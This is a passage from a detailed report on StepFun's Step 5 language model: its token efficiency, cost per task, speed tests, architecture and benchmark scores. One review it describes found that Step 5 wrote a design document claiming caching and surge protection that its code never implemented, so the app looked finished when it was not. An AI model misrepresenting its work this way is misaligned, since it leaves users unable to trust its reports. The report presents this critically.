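Cost fell less than output because customers also pay for input. If prices and input costs stayed the same, the whole saving came from the output part of the bill. Cutting that part by 53% reduced the total by 36%, so its share of the preview's bill was:

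0.36 ÷ 0.53 = 0.68, or about 68%

This is probably too high, because input costs likely fell too. In an agentic task, shorter replies also leave less history to resend, and a model that needs fewer turns saves even more. EconoTimes reports that StepFun called lower token use the main reason for the lower cost, which fits either explanation.

An older bill gives a rough check on output tokens' share of the cost. In September, Artificial Analysis spent $918.34 running the preview through its suite, and the model produced 160 million output tokens. At $2.70 per million, those tokens cost $432, or 47% of the bill. The share in the weighted average may differ, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the suite and the bill doesn't use the per-task weights. If the share were 47% there too, input costs would have to have fallen by about 21% to produce the 36% saving.

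In the same September run, the preview used 160 million output tokens, while the median for comparable models was 90 million. A 38% cut would bring the preview's total down to about 99 million, still slightly above that median. Part of Step 5's improvement is therefore a correction of the preview's high token use. However, StepFun says that Step 5 used the fewest tokens of any Chinese model in the newer comparison, with each model at its highest reasoning effort.

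### What the saving means for a customer's bill

The saving depends on how much of a job's cost comes from output. The table applies a 53% cut in output to the earlier examples, at Together AI's listed prices. The repair agent's input shrinks too, because its history is shorter.

| Job | Original cost | Cost with 53% less output | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case file: 200,000 tokens in, 5,000 out | $0.214 | $0.206 | 3% |
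| Short brief: 2,000 tokens in, 10,000 out | $0.029 | $0.015 | 49% |
| 50-turn repair, without caching | $4.81 | $4.09 | 15% |
| 50-turn repair, with perfect caching | $0.75 | $0.59 | 21% |

Someone who mainly asks short questions about long documents would hardly notice the difference. For an agent, the number of turns matters at least as much as the length of each reply. If the repair agent wrote 53% less per turn and finished in 40 turns instead of 50, the job would cost about $0.43 with perfect caching, a saving of 43%.

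### Timing the two versions side by side

The best public comparison outside the benchmarks is 爱范儿's *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026), a hands-on test from the day after the release. The reviewer ran Step 5 and the preview in the same harness, with the same prompts, tool permissions and running environment. The tasks were to build interactive scenes with Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in a web browser.

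The first was a virtual card table. It had to let the user deal, flip and drag cards and change the card-back design, and the cards had to bend, spring back and cast shadows. The preview took 71 minutes and Step 5 took 14 minutes 38 seconds, 79% less. The reviewer also found Step 5's visual style more consistent.

The second was a pair of floating islands in pixel style, one icy and one forested, with a rope bridge between them and a campfire the player could use. The preview took 47 minutes 34 seconds and Step 5 took 15 minutes 38 seconds, 67% less. The reviewer said Step 5 also followed the detailed instructions more closely. In a third task, a bay that the player explores by boat, both versions produced the main functions. The reviewer preferred Step 5's boat and scenery but gave no times.

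These large differences are in time, not tokens. A model can finish sooner because it writes less, its server is faster, or it spends less time waiting for tools. The reviewer saw far fewer long pauses for thinking in the first two tasks and suggested this was one reason for the shorter times.

Step 5 probably finished the card-table test faster than the preview mainly because it had less to write or fewer tools to wait for, rather than because of server speed. In a separate drawing test, Step 5 produced 2,019 tokens in 22 seconds and 8,493 in 90 seconds, or about 92 and 94 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis had measured about 100 for the preview in September. This explanation assumes the preview ran at a similar speed during the card-table test.

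The test covers only a few tasks of one kind, apparently with a single run of each. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run can take a very different amount of time. One bad run by the preview could account for much of the 71 minutes. The reviewer also judged the results by eye, with no sign that the comparison was blind. The times make a real improvement very likely, but they are weak evidence that another job will run four or five times faster.

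Developers had noticed the speed before the release. StepFun put an early version of Step 5 on the coding platforms Qoder and OpenCode in late November under the name HungerG, without saying who made it. 爱范儿 cites a developer called Bhavy, who had it generate three scenes, including a running rooster and a collapsing building. It took less time than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on all three, by up to about 83%. That comparison is also small, and it is weak evidence of how many tokens either model used.

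### Choosing how much the model thinks

Step 5 is a reasoning model, which Raschka defines in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* as one that outputs an intermediate trace, working through a question step by step. Reasoning effort is a setting for how long that trace should be. A low setting suits a simple request, while a hard problem may need a higher one.

StepFun gives Step 5 four levels: low, medium, high and maximum. 爱范儿 used all four to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test popularized by the programmer Simon Willison. The model has to write code that draws the picture, so the task tests its grasp of shapes as well as its programming.

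| Effort | Time | Output tokens | Output cost at $2.70 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 seconds | 2,019 | 0.5 cents |
| Medium | 30 seconds | not reported | |
| High | 43 seconds | not reported | |
| Maximum | 90 seconds | 8,493 | 2.3 cents |

All the pictures showed a complete pelican on a bicycle, with more detail at higher settings. The reviewer thought the lowest setting was good enough for many simple tasks. The lowest setting used 76% fewer tokens than the maximum, which is a larger reduction than the average from the preview to Step 5.

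Developers who want a smaller bill should therefore try the lower settings on their own work. StepFun's claim to the lowest token use among Chinese models applies to maximum effort, so it doesn't show what the other levels save. A drawing also has no right answer, whereas on a difficult programming task a low setting could lead to a mistake that takes several more turns to fix, making the whole job cost more. Developers should also check that Together AI accepts all four levels.

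### Longer jobs and unfinished work

爱范儿 also gave Step 5 a much longer task, based on another of Willison's ideas. The model had to turn Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, into a giant walking robot using real map data. It fetched roads, buildings and waterways from OpenStreetMap, a free map database, and changed its method after the site rejected three requests. It then wrote an animation in which the buildings break apart and form a robot that walks 12.8 kilometres along the Pearl River. Step 5 installed a browser testing tool and used screenshots to check its work.

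The job took 36 minutes 54 seconds, with 62,416 output tokens, 83 tool calls and no human help. The result met all eight criteria the reviewer had set in advance. At Together AI's price, the output would cost about 17 cents. 爱范儿 doesn't give the number of input tokens, which may well have cost more than the output over 83 tool calls.

At about 93 tokens per second, writing 62,416 tokens takes 11 minutes. The other 26 minutes presumably went on running tools, downloading data and reading input, and shorter thinking can do little to reduce that time. The task shows that Step 5 can complete a long job with modest output, but not how many tokens it saved, because the reviewer didn't run the preview on the same task.

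A trial by 光锥智能 raises the question of what the model leaves out. The reviewer asked Step 5 for a web app with a feed of short videos, and it built one in about ten minutes. Some parts were very reliable. When 200 simulated users liked the same video at once, the count rose by exactly 200, from 431 to 631. When 100 users each sent the same like five times, the app accepted 100 requests and rejected the 400 duplicates.

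But Step 5 had also written a design document for the app that described several layers of caching and protection against traffic surges. The code had neither, and the app queried the database directly every time someone loaded the feed. A developer who needed those features would have to use more tokens to add them, so the finished work would cost more than the first bill.

The reviewer suspected that the small number of active parameters makes the model forget requirements. The trial can't show this, because it didn't include a larger model or the preview. Shorter reasoning or a loosely worded request could also be the cause. A fair test of token use has to count all the tokens needed to reach a result that passes the same checks, including those spent on repairs.

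### Why StepFun wanted shorter reasoning

StepFun says in its launch text that it tuned the final version of Step 5 to remove redundant reasoning. The text uses the phrase 雷霆大思考 (roughly "thunderous big thinking"), Chinese developers' nickname for a model that thinks for far too long.

Zhu Yibo, StepFun's co-founder and chief technology officer, had argued in July for faster models. About 20 tokens per second is enough for a chatbot, which only has to keep up with its reader. But people who hand a job to an agent don't want to read its reasoning and just wait for the result. In DoNews' *阶跃星辰朱亦博：Agent时代，让用户在屏幕前等半分钟是灾难* (2026), he calls even a half-minute wait in front of the screen a disaster.

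A model can finish a task sooner by producing each token faster or by using fewer tokens, and using fewer tokens also lowers the customer's bill. The day after Step 5's release, Zhu Yibo wrote on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that token efficiency had been one of the highest priorities for the model. In Zhu's view, what matters is how soon the whole task is finished, and lengthening the reasoning to gain a few points on a benchmark makes the model worse to use. 爱范儿 reports that Zhu credited both post-training and unusual choices in the architecture for the improvement.

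### How a deeper network could save tokens

The main architectural choice is a network that StepFun calls "narrow and deep". A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and its depth is the number of layers. The same number of parameters can make a few wide layers or many narrow ones. StepFun chose 92 layers, which DoNews' *阶跃杀回第一梯队，Agent开始算总账* (2026) describes as aggressive for a model of this class.

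Depth matters because layers work in sequence. To answer "In which country was the author of this novel born?", a model has to identify the author, then the birthplace, then the country, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A network with enough layers may do all three before it writes its first word. One with too few has to write down an intermediate result, such as the author's name, and read it back when it produces the next token. Written thinking lets a model carry out a longer chain of steps than its layers allow, but the customer pays for every token.

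Zhang Xiangyu, StepFun's chief scientist, explained the choice of a deeper network to students and staff at Tsinghua University. He said that a deeper network could in theory do more reasoning internally, which would let it work out more without writing and shorten the visible chain of reasoning (郑, 2026, *反思“窄而深”*). Token efficiency was among the measures the team cared about most when it designed the model.

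### Why depth can't explain the gain over the preview

The preview had the same architecture, as 甲子光年 noted in *阶跃下一代基模已完成预训练，张祥雨解答Step 5高效率背后技术思考* (2026), so the difference between the two versions must come from something StepFun changed afterwards, probably the post-training.

In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text from a huge general collection and train it on examples of good work, or let it attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts. If the examples contain short, correct solutions, or if the rewards favour them, the model learns to stop once it has an answer. If the rewards depend only on the final answer, the model may learn to check the same point repeatedly, because extra checking occasionally helps and isn't penalised.

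Chief scientist Zhang Xiangyu's account supports this explanation. 郑 reports that Zhang attributed much of Step 5's token efficiency to good post-training data and said there was no clear causal evidence that greater depth improves it directly. He also said that adding layers had not truly solved multi-step reasoning. Because he had every reason to praise the design, these admissions are more credible than the usual launch claims.

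Zhu Yibo's account is still compatible with it. Depth may have made shorter reasoning possible, and post-training may then have taught the model to do it. A shallower model with the same training might have lost accuracy when it cut its reasoning by half. But the preview used 160 million tokens, so 92 layers don't produce brief reasoning by themselves.

Settling the matter would take a controlled experiment. StepFun would have to train a deep model and a shallow one with the same total and active size, data and post-training, then compare how many tokens each needs to reach the same accuracy. This would be extremely expensive at Step 5's size, but smaller models could give a first indication.

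### The looped alternative

Zhang Xiangyu suggested that a future design could combine a looped transformer with intermediate supervision. A looped transformer passes a token through the same group of layers several times, so 30 layers used three times give 90 steps of processing with the parameters of 30. Intermediate supervision gives the network feedback on its intermediate steps as well as its final output. Training would increase the depth gradually to make the model use the extra steps.

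This addresses a weakness of simply adding layers. When training scores only the final output, nothing forces the later layers to do a further step of reasoning, and they may only slightly adjust an answer that earlier layers have already found. Feedback at each stage could train them to do that further step.

Each pass through a loop takes computation, even though it adds no parameters. A looped model might write half as many tokens but need twice the computation for each one, which would give its host little reason to charge less per task. Zhang Xiangyu suggested looping as a possibility for a redesign. StepFun has already finished pre-training its next base model, but the suggestion alone doesn't show that this model uses a loop.

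## How capable is Step 5?

Step 5 is a large improvement on Step 5 Preview, but still well below the leading models. It scores 40 on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark from Artificial Analysis, while the preview scores 29 on the same version of the index. The best model scored 58 when that version came out in October. 光锥智能 puts Step 5 in 14th place overall.

### What the Intelligence Index measures

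The Index combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis gives the following weights for version 5.0.1.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce documents for long business projects from a large set of source files |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office workflows across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce |
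| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change real open-source code well enough for its maintainer to accept the change |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Do programming and system administration from a command line |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks from a command line |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
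| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions without making up answers |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert questions in many fields without tools |

The Index is a weighted average of test scores, most of which are percentages. If a model gains ten points on a test with a 15% weight, its Index score rises by 1.5 points. AA-Briefcase instead uses Elo, the rating system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. To include it, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

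Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of the Index now comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. This makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on the test material, whether deliberately or by accident.

The Index mainly covers English text, with images in some tests, so it provides little evidence of how well Step 5 works in Chinese or understands video.

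### Why the preview's score fell from 44 to 29

In September, Artificial Analysis gave the preview a score of 44 on version 4.3 of the Index, which had ten tests. By 22 November, its StepFun page listed the same model at 29 on version 5.0.1. The scores differ because version 5 dropped three of the old tests, revised three others, and added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science.

Step 5 scored 40, which is 11 points higher than the preview's 29 on the same tests. The preview's score in the September announcement was four points higher than Step 5's, but the two aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't mean the finished model is worse.

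Subtracting 15 from a version 4.3 score doesn't reliably give the version 5 score, because the change varies by model. The preview lost 15 points, but Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra gained four, rising from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.

Earlier updates also changed Index scores substantially, so a score means little without its version number. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1, and a month later it scored 51 on version 4.3. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, implies that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 53 in mid-August. That model scored 36 on version 4.3.

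The preview also lost ground to its rivals. It rose to second place among open models in September, ahead of Kimi K3, according to 爱范儿's *24 小时内，阶跃新旗舰 Step 5 Preview 晋升至 AA 全球开源前二！* (2026). On version 5, it is three points behind both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3.

One possible reason is that version 5 gives more weight to long coding and research tasks, which the preview did poorly on. Another is that the old public tests resembled material in the preview's training data, an advantage it loses on private questions. The scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

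### How Step 5 compares with the leaders

The table sets Step 5 beside some of the models in the October announcement of version 5. Most ran at their maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Developer | Index score, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
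| **Step 5** | StepFun | **40** |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |
| **Step 5 Preview** | StepFun | **29** |

Developers have released newer models since October, so Step 5's distance from the top in December is probably greater than 18 points.

Reasoning effort also makes a large difference. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5, the October leader, scored only 35 at its lowest setting. Step 5 scored slightly higher than that, presumably at its highest setting.

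StepFun claims in its launch text, carried by 爱范儿, that Step 5 ranks first among tested models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. The October results mostly support this. Step 5 scored 40, while the best models with public weights at the time, whose sizes are easy to check, scored 32.

The possible exception is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 before Moonshot AI published its weights. StepFun's claim is wrong if that model has fewer than a trillion parameters, but it probably has at least that many, because Moonshot's Kimi K2 already had about a trillion in 2025.

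The claim depends heavily on the word "known" because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their main models. Some of the models ranked above Step 5 could therefore be smaller. The financial news outlet Yicai kept the qualification in its report but ran a headline without it, claiming that Step 5 leads all models under a trillion parameters, which nobody outside the three companies can check.

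A model's total size is also only a rough guide to its ability. In August, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. A model's score is therefore more useful to a customer than first place in its size class.

### Results on coding and office work

Four component scores are public for both versions. 光锥智能 reported them from StepFun's launch material. The last column gives the highest score in the October announcement.

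| Test | Step 5 Preview | Step 5 | Highest in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 11.6% | 25.1% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench | 33.8% | 44.4% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1,421 Elo | 1,479 Elo | 1,812 Elo (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| AutomationBench-AA | 51% | 65.5% | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

**FrontierCode** shows the largest relative gain, with Step 5 scoring more than twice as high as the preview. The AI company Cognition built the benchmark's 132 tasks with open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project. Ordinary software tests check each change, and another language model compares it with a list of requirements. A change that fails any essential check scores zero.

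Step 5 scores about the same on this test as some models that score much higher overall. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 25.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, higher than Step 5 and both of those models, although it is eight points below Step 5 on the Index. A team that mainly wants code changes for existing projects should therefore not choose a model by the Index alone.

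**Terminal-Bench** gives the model a command line and a task such as configuring a server, processing data or fixing a security problem. The model gets credit for a task only if the result passes every check. StepFun's figures are for version 4.1, while the October scores are for version 4.0, so the comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 67% is approximate.

StepFun's launch text doesn't make clear who ran version 4.1, but the scores suggest that Artificial Analysis tested both the preview and Step 5. Artificial Analysis runs 66 Terminal-Bench tasks three times each, for 198 attempts. The preview's 33.8% matches 67 passes out of 198, and Step 5's 44.4% matches 88, though this could be a coincidence. With so few tasks, a different selection of similar ones could easily move a score by about five points.

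**AA-Briefcase** imitates several weeks of office work. The model gets a folder of emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other records and must produce finished files without asking questions. Other language models judge the results on accuracy, depth of analysis and presentation, partly by comparing two models' work on the same task.

The standard formula turns a difference in Elo ratings into an expected win rate:

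win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Step 5 is rated 58 points above the preview, so it would be expected to win about 58% of comparisons between the two on the same tasks. This is a modest gain, and someone who compared only a few documents might not notice it. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is rated 333 points above Step 5, Step 5 would be expected to win about 13%. These percentages are approximate because Artificial Analysis adjusts its ratings for the reliability of the judges.

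**AutomationBench-AA** measures how well the model completes workflows in simulated business apps, such as updating a customer record and notifying the right colleague. Each task has objectives and guardrails (conditions the model must not break). If the model breaks a guardrail, it scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved.

EconoTimes describes the 65.5% as a partial-credit result, which fits this method. The score doesn't mean that Step 5 finished 65.5% of the workflows. A model could get nearly the same score by achieving about two-thirds of the objectives in every task without finishing any task. A company that wants to run these workflows without supervision needs to know how many the model completes in full.

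### Where the rest of the improvement came from

The weights show how much each of these gains added to the Index:

- FrontierCode: 13.5 points × 15% = 2.0
- Terminal-Bench: 10.6 points × 10% = 1.1
- AutomationBench-AA: 14.5 points × 5% = 0.7
- AA-Briefcase: 2.9 points after conversion × 15% = 0.4

Together they account for about 4.2 of the 11 points. The other 6.8 must come from the remaining five tests, which make up 55% of the Index and cover science, factual knowledge and long documents. Step 5's average score on those five must have risen by about 12 points, from roughly 26 to 38. This calculation treats the two versions of Terminal-Bench as equivalent.

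That is surprising, because StepFun promoted Step 5 mainly for software and office work. Post-training usually adds little factual knowledge, so the model probably improved more at research tasks and physics problems than at recalling facts. It may also have learned to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis bases 5% of the Index on avoiding false answers, which a model can get better at without learning new facts.

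### StepFun's own tests

Artificial Analysis ran the Index and the tests with "AA" in their names, but StepFun chose which of those Step 5 results to publicise. Other figures come from StepFun's own testing and deserve less weight.

Faisal reports that Step 5 scored 74.8% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. StepFun ran the preview in a harness it chose, and the harness can change a score considerably. Faisal notes that at launch the only public data from outside the company came from Artificial Analysis.

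StepFun also built its own benchmarks for the preview. StepCodeBench covers 553 code repositories and 33 programming languages, with tasks such as fixing bugs, adding features and setting up software. Three finance tests cover finding current information, valuing a company, and producing a full research report. StepFun described the preview's results on all of these as strong, but it also decided what counts as success on them and may have used similar tasks in training.

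Tests written by others are somewhat better evidence, even when StepFun runs them. StepFun placed the preview behind only GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 on FrontierFinance (220 investment questions with 11,543 marking criteria), the deep-research test DRACO and a set of command-line tasks. 智东西 adds that the preview beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on all three.

This result is much better than the preview's 29 on the Index, where GLM-5.3 is ahead. The two results probably differ partly because the preview is stronger in finance and research than in other fields, and partly because StepFun publicised the tests on which the preview did best.

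### Two 24-hour experiments

StepFun also gave the preview two long research jobs, with 24 hours for each, and compared the results with Claude Opus 5.

In the first, the GPU job mentioned earlier, the preview had to write a kernel (a small program that does one kind of calculation on the chip) for a memory-saving form of attention on a single NVIDIA H100. StepFun reports that the preview's best kernel reached 508 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) after about 22 hours. Opus 5's reached 493.

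The preview therefore led by 3%. Reaching that speed from a written description is impressive, because kernel optimisation is specialist work. But a 3% lead is too small to show which model is better at it, since a second run of either could give a higher or lower result.

In the second experiment, the preview had to improve Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model from Alibaba. It could use a separate service to label training data. It chose the data, retrained the model, checked the effect and tried again. The small model's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 53.3% to 60%. StepFun says Opus 5 raised the small model to the same score but used more tokens on labelling.

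AIME24 has only 30 problems, so if StepFun counted a single attempt at each, the gain from 53.3% to 60% was two more correct answers, 18 instead of 16. It is also unclear whether the preview had access to its AIME24 scores while it worked. If it did, it may have selected data that happened to suit those 30 problems, and the gain might not carry over to others.

Each experiment is a single demonstration that StepFun chose to publish. The experiments show that the preview could work productively for most of a day, which many models can't do. They don't establish that the preview matches Opus 5 at research, and Step 5 itself may do better or worse than the preview.

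### A reviewer's three jobs

光锥智能 tested the finished model in a review published on the Chinese technology site TMTPost the day after the release. According to the review's title, Step 5 works briskly but occasionally slacks off. The reviewer gave the model three jobs and load-tested the last one.

The first was an animated 3D model of a V8 engine. This is a good test because parts visibly pass through each other if the angle between the cylinders, the shape of the crankshaft or the firing order is wrong. Step 5 got all three right. It calculated the pistons' movement with the real formula for a crank and connecting rod, instead of the sine wave a simpler program would have used. It also had two cylinders delivering power at any moment, as a V8 should.

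The second was a website that introduces beginners to classical German philosophy. The reviewer found it clear but not very deep, then looked up every factual statement on the page and found none that Step 5 had invented. The only doubtful point came from differences between translations. This is encouraging, but the subject is well documented, and models are more likely to invent facts about obscure subjects.

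The third was the short-video app whose code lacked the caching and traffic protection described in its design document. The reviewer had in mind an architecture for 300,000 requests per second. The load tests the app passed involved at most 500 requests, so they don't show whether it could handle the intended traffic, and without caching it almost certainly couldn't.

The unfinished app is the most useful result for developers because the fault was hard to see. The app looked complete, and someone who read only the document would have believed the protections were there. The reviewer compares Step 5 to a quick colleague who is clever enough but not the cleverest. It does well when the task is clearly divided and the acceptance criteria are firm. If it has to plan a whole project itself, it may skip work that nobody is checking.

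The review covers only three jobs, but it sensibly advises developers to give Step 5 a list of requirements and check the code against each one, by hand or with automated tests.

### The HungerG trial and usage rankings

The anonymous trial of HungerG, the early version of Step 5, began late on 23 November. 光锥智能 reports that the model processed 1.2 trillion tokens in one day on OpenCode, ranking third behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a Tencent model.

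StepFun claimed the anonymous model HungerG as its own on 30 November with a video captioned "HungerG, step into the light. Step 5 is coming." Its chairman, Yin Qi, said the name came from *The Hunger Games*. He described the model as smarter and more efficient than the preview, according to *阶跃星辰认领匿名模型HungerG，新一代旗舰模型Step 5将发布* (郑, 2026).

An anonymous trial has one advantage over a benchmark, which is that developers brought their own work and had no brand to influence them. Heavy use therefore suggests that many found the model worth trying, and if they were still using it after a week, it was probably helping them. 郑 reports that HungerG also reached the top three in OpenCode's weekly ranking. That is better evidence than one busy day, but a week is still a short period for a new model that people were curious about.

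But a ranking by tokens doesn't count users, completed tasks or satisfied customers. The 50-turn repair job used earlier to illustrate costs takes about 4.7 million tokens, so about 250,000 such jobs would use 1.2 trillion. A fairly small number of companies running agents all day could account for many of those jobs. A low price or free trial also attracts work that developers would otherwise give to another model.

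Models that write more rank higher in such rankings, so Step 5 would fall if it did the preview's work with half the output, even though its users would be better off. The preview ranked second on OpenRouter less than two weeks before Artificial Analysis published the version of the Index on which it scores 29.

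## Is Step 5 cheap compared with other models?

Step 5 is cheap for what it can do, but it isn't among the cheapest models. On Together AI, its tokens cost a little over a third as much as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the Intelligence Index, and nearly three times as much as those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores lower. The total cost also depends on how many tokens each model uses and how often it succeeds.

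### List prices

A blended price combines the input and output prices into one number. A common version assumes three input tokens for every output token:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

For Step 5 this gives (3 × $1.00 + $2.70) ÷ 4, or about $1.43 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis now uses a different mix, with seven cached input tokens and two new input tokens for every output token, because long agentic tasks resend so much text. The table shows both mixes.

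The prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API*. The cached prices and other rivals' rates come from LLM Gateway's catalogue of Together AI models. The last row is a median that Artificial Analysis reported in September for a group of open and closed models.

| Model | Input | Output | Blended, 3:1 | Blended, mostly cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $1.54 |
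| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 | $0.90 |
| **Step 5** | $1.00 | $2.70 | $1.43 | $0.54 |
| Tencent Hy4 | $0.83 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.53 | $0.18 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 | $0.10 |
| Median, September | $1.88 | $10.00 | $3.91 | |

Step 5's input costs half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and its output costs about a quarter as much, so the price gap is widest on jobs with long answers.

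The median makes Step 5 look cheaper than it is because the median covers only models with a blended price above $1. This excludes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

Open models often cost the same on different hosts. Tencent Cloud, for example, charges the same as Together AI for Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. DeepSeek's own service is an exception. According to VentureBeat's launch coverage (Franzen, 2026), DeepSeek charges $0.15 and $0.60 for V4.1 Flash at off-peak hours and twice as much at peak. Together AI charges DeepSeek's peak rate at all hours.

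Step 5 may also be cheaper from StepFun for agentic work. OpenRouter lists StepFun's cached-input price for the preview at $0.05 per million tokens, half the price LLM Gateway lists for Step 5 on Together AI. If StepFun charges the same for Step 5, the 50-turn repair job would cost $0.53 instead of $0.75, assuming perfect caching.

Together AI lists a single input price for Step 5, which helps with very long prompts. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists separate long-context prices for OpenAI's recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, for prompts over 272,000 tokens. Tencent Cloud doubles its prices for an older MiniMax model, MiniMax-M3, above 512,000 tokens.

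### When cheaper tokens make a larger bill

GLM-5.3 has about half the blended price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it costs more per benchmark task ($4.92 versus $3.59 on Artificial Analysis' *Together AI* page). The most likely reason is that GLM-5.3 uses many more tokens for the same work.

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task, rather than cost per token, determines model pricing. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as the company's Opus model but makes up much of the difference by solving the same problem with fewer tokens.

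A bill can also fall while the list price stays the same. This happened with Step 5, which StepFun kept at the preview's price, and with GLM-5.3, which has the same token prices as GLM-5.2. According to FriendliAI (2026), a model-hosting company, GLM-5.3 costs less per task than GLM-5.2 on three software benchmarks because it takes 12% to 45% fewer turns.

The preview's output price was 73% below the median, but its wordiness reduced the saving when Artificial Analysis ran it through its suite in September. Its output cost $432, which is 52% less than the $900 bill for a model with the median output of 90 million tokens and the median price of $10.00 per million.

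### What a benchmark task costs now

Artificial Analysis counts cached input and thinking in its cost per task, and weights each test as the Index does. A new version of the Index can therefore change the cost per task even when token prices don't change. The preview cost $0.71 per task on version 4.3, $1.03 on version 4.3.2 and $2.35 on version 5.0.1, all at the same token prices.

These are some of the models on Together AI, all measured on version 5.0.2:

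| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | $3.59 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | $4.92 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 | $0.78 or $0.84 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | $1.31 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 29 | $0.46 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28 | $0.69 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has two prices because Together AI offers it through two endpoints. The more expensive endpoint takes 4.5 minutes per task, and the cheaper one takes 10.6 minutes.

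Artificial Analysis's list doesn't include Step 5. EconoTimes reported that StepFun claimed a 36% cut, which would bring the preview's $2.35 down to about $1.50. This estimate is rough because the 36% probably comes from version 5.0.2, while the $2.35 comes from version 5.0.1. The two versions list the same tests except for an update to Terminal-Bench, which makes up 10% of the score.

Together AI's higher price for cached input could also raise the cost. If Artificial Analysis used StepFun's cached-input price of $0.05 for the preview, and its test tasks had the same mix of tokens as the 50-turn repair job, Step 5 would cost about $2.15 per task on Together AI.

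Step 5 costs much less than Kimi K3.1 Pro and much more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by either figure. Its score of 40 also falls between their scores, which are far apart. No model on Artificial Analysis's Together AI list both scores higher than Step 5 and costs less per task. A customer who finds DeepSeek V4.1 Flash good enough would pay about twice as much for Step 5 and gain little.

The preview was much worse value. It scored 29 at $2.35 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 32 at about a third of that cost. On version 5 of the Index, the preview was far from the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no rival beats on both ability and cost, although StepFun had presented it as extending that frontier.

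### The comparison with Claude Opus 5

StepFun also said at the preview's launch that the model cost one-eighth as much per task as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The preview cost $0.71 on version 4.3, so Opus 5 would need to cost about $5.70 on the same version for the claim to hold. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed without Opus 5's actual cost on that version.

A gap of this size would not be unusual. On DeepSWE, the software-engineering benchmark, Together AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost 5.4 times as much per attempt as GLM-5.3.

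StepFun then said that the preview offers equal ability at lower cost, which doesn't follow. On version 4.3, Opus 5 scored 51 and the preview scored 44. A customer would have paid far less, which is often a good deal, but for a weaker model.

The ratio also can't be applied to Step 5. The preview's cost per task more than tripled between versions 4.3 and 5.0.1, and Opus 5's may have changed by a different factor. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the original comparison is out of date.

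### Paying for failed attempts

Cost per task counts failures and successes alike, but a customer usually wants a finished job. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the customer needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so:

expected cost per success = c ÷ p

Suppose the 50-turn repair job costs $0.75 per attempt on Step 5 and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs $1.50. A model that costs $1.20 per attempt but succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper overall, at $1.33 per success.

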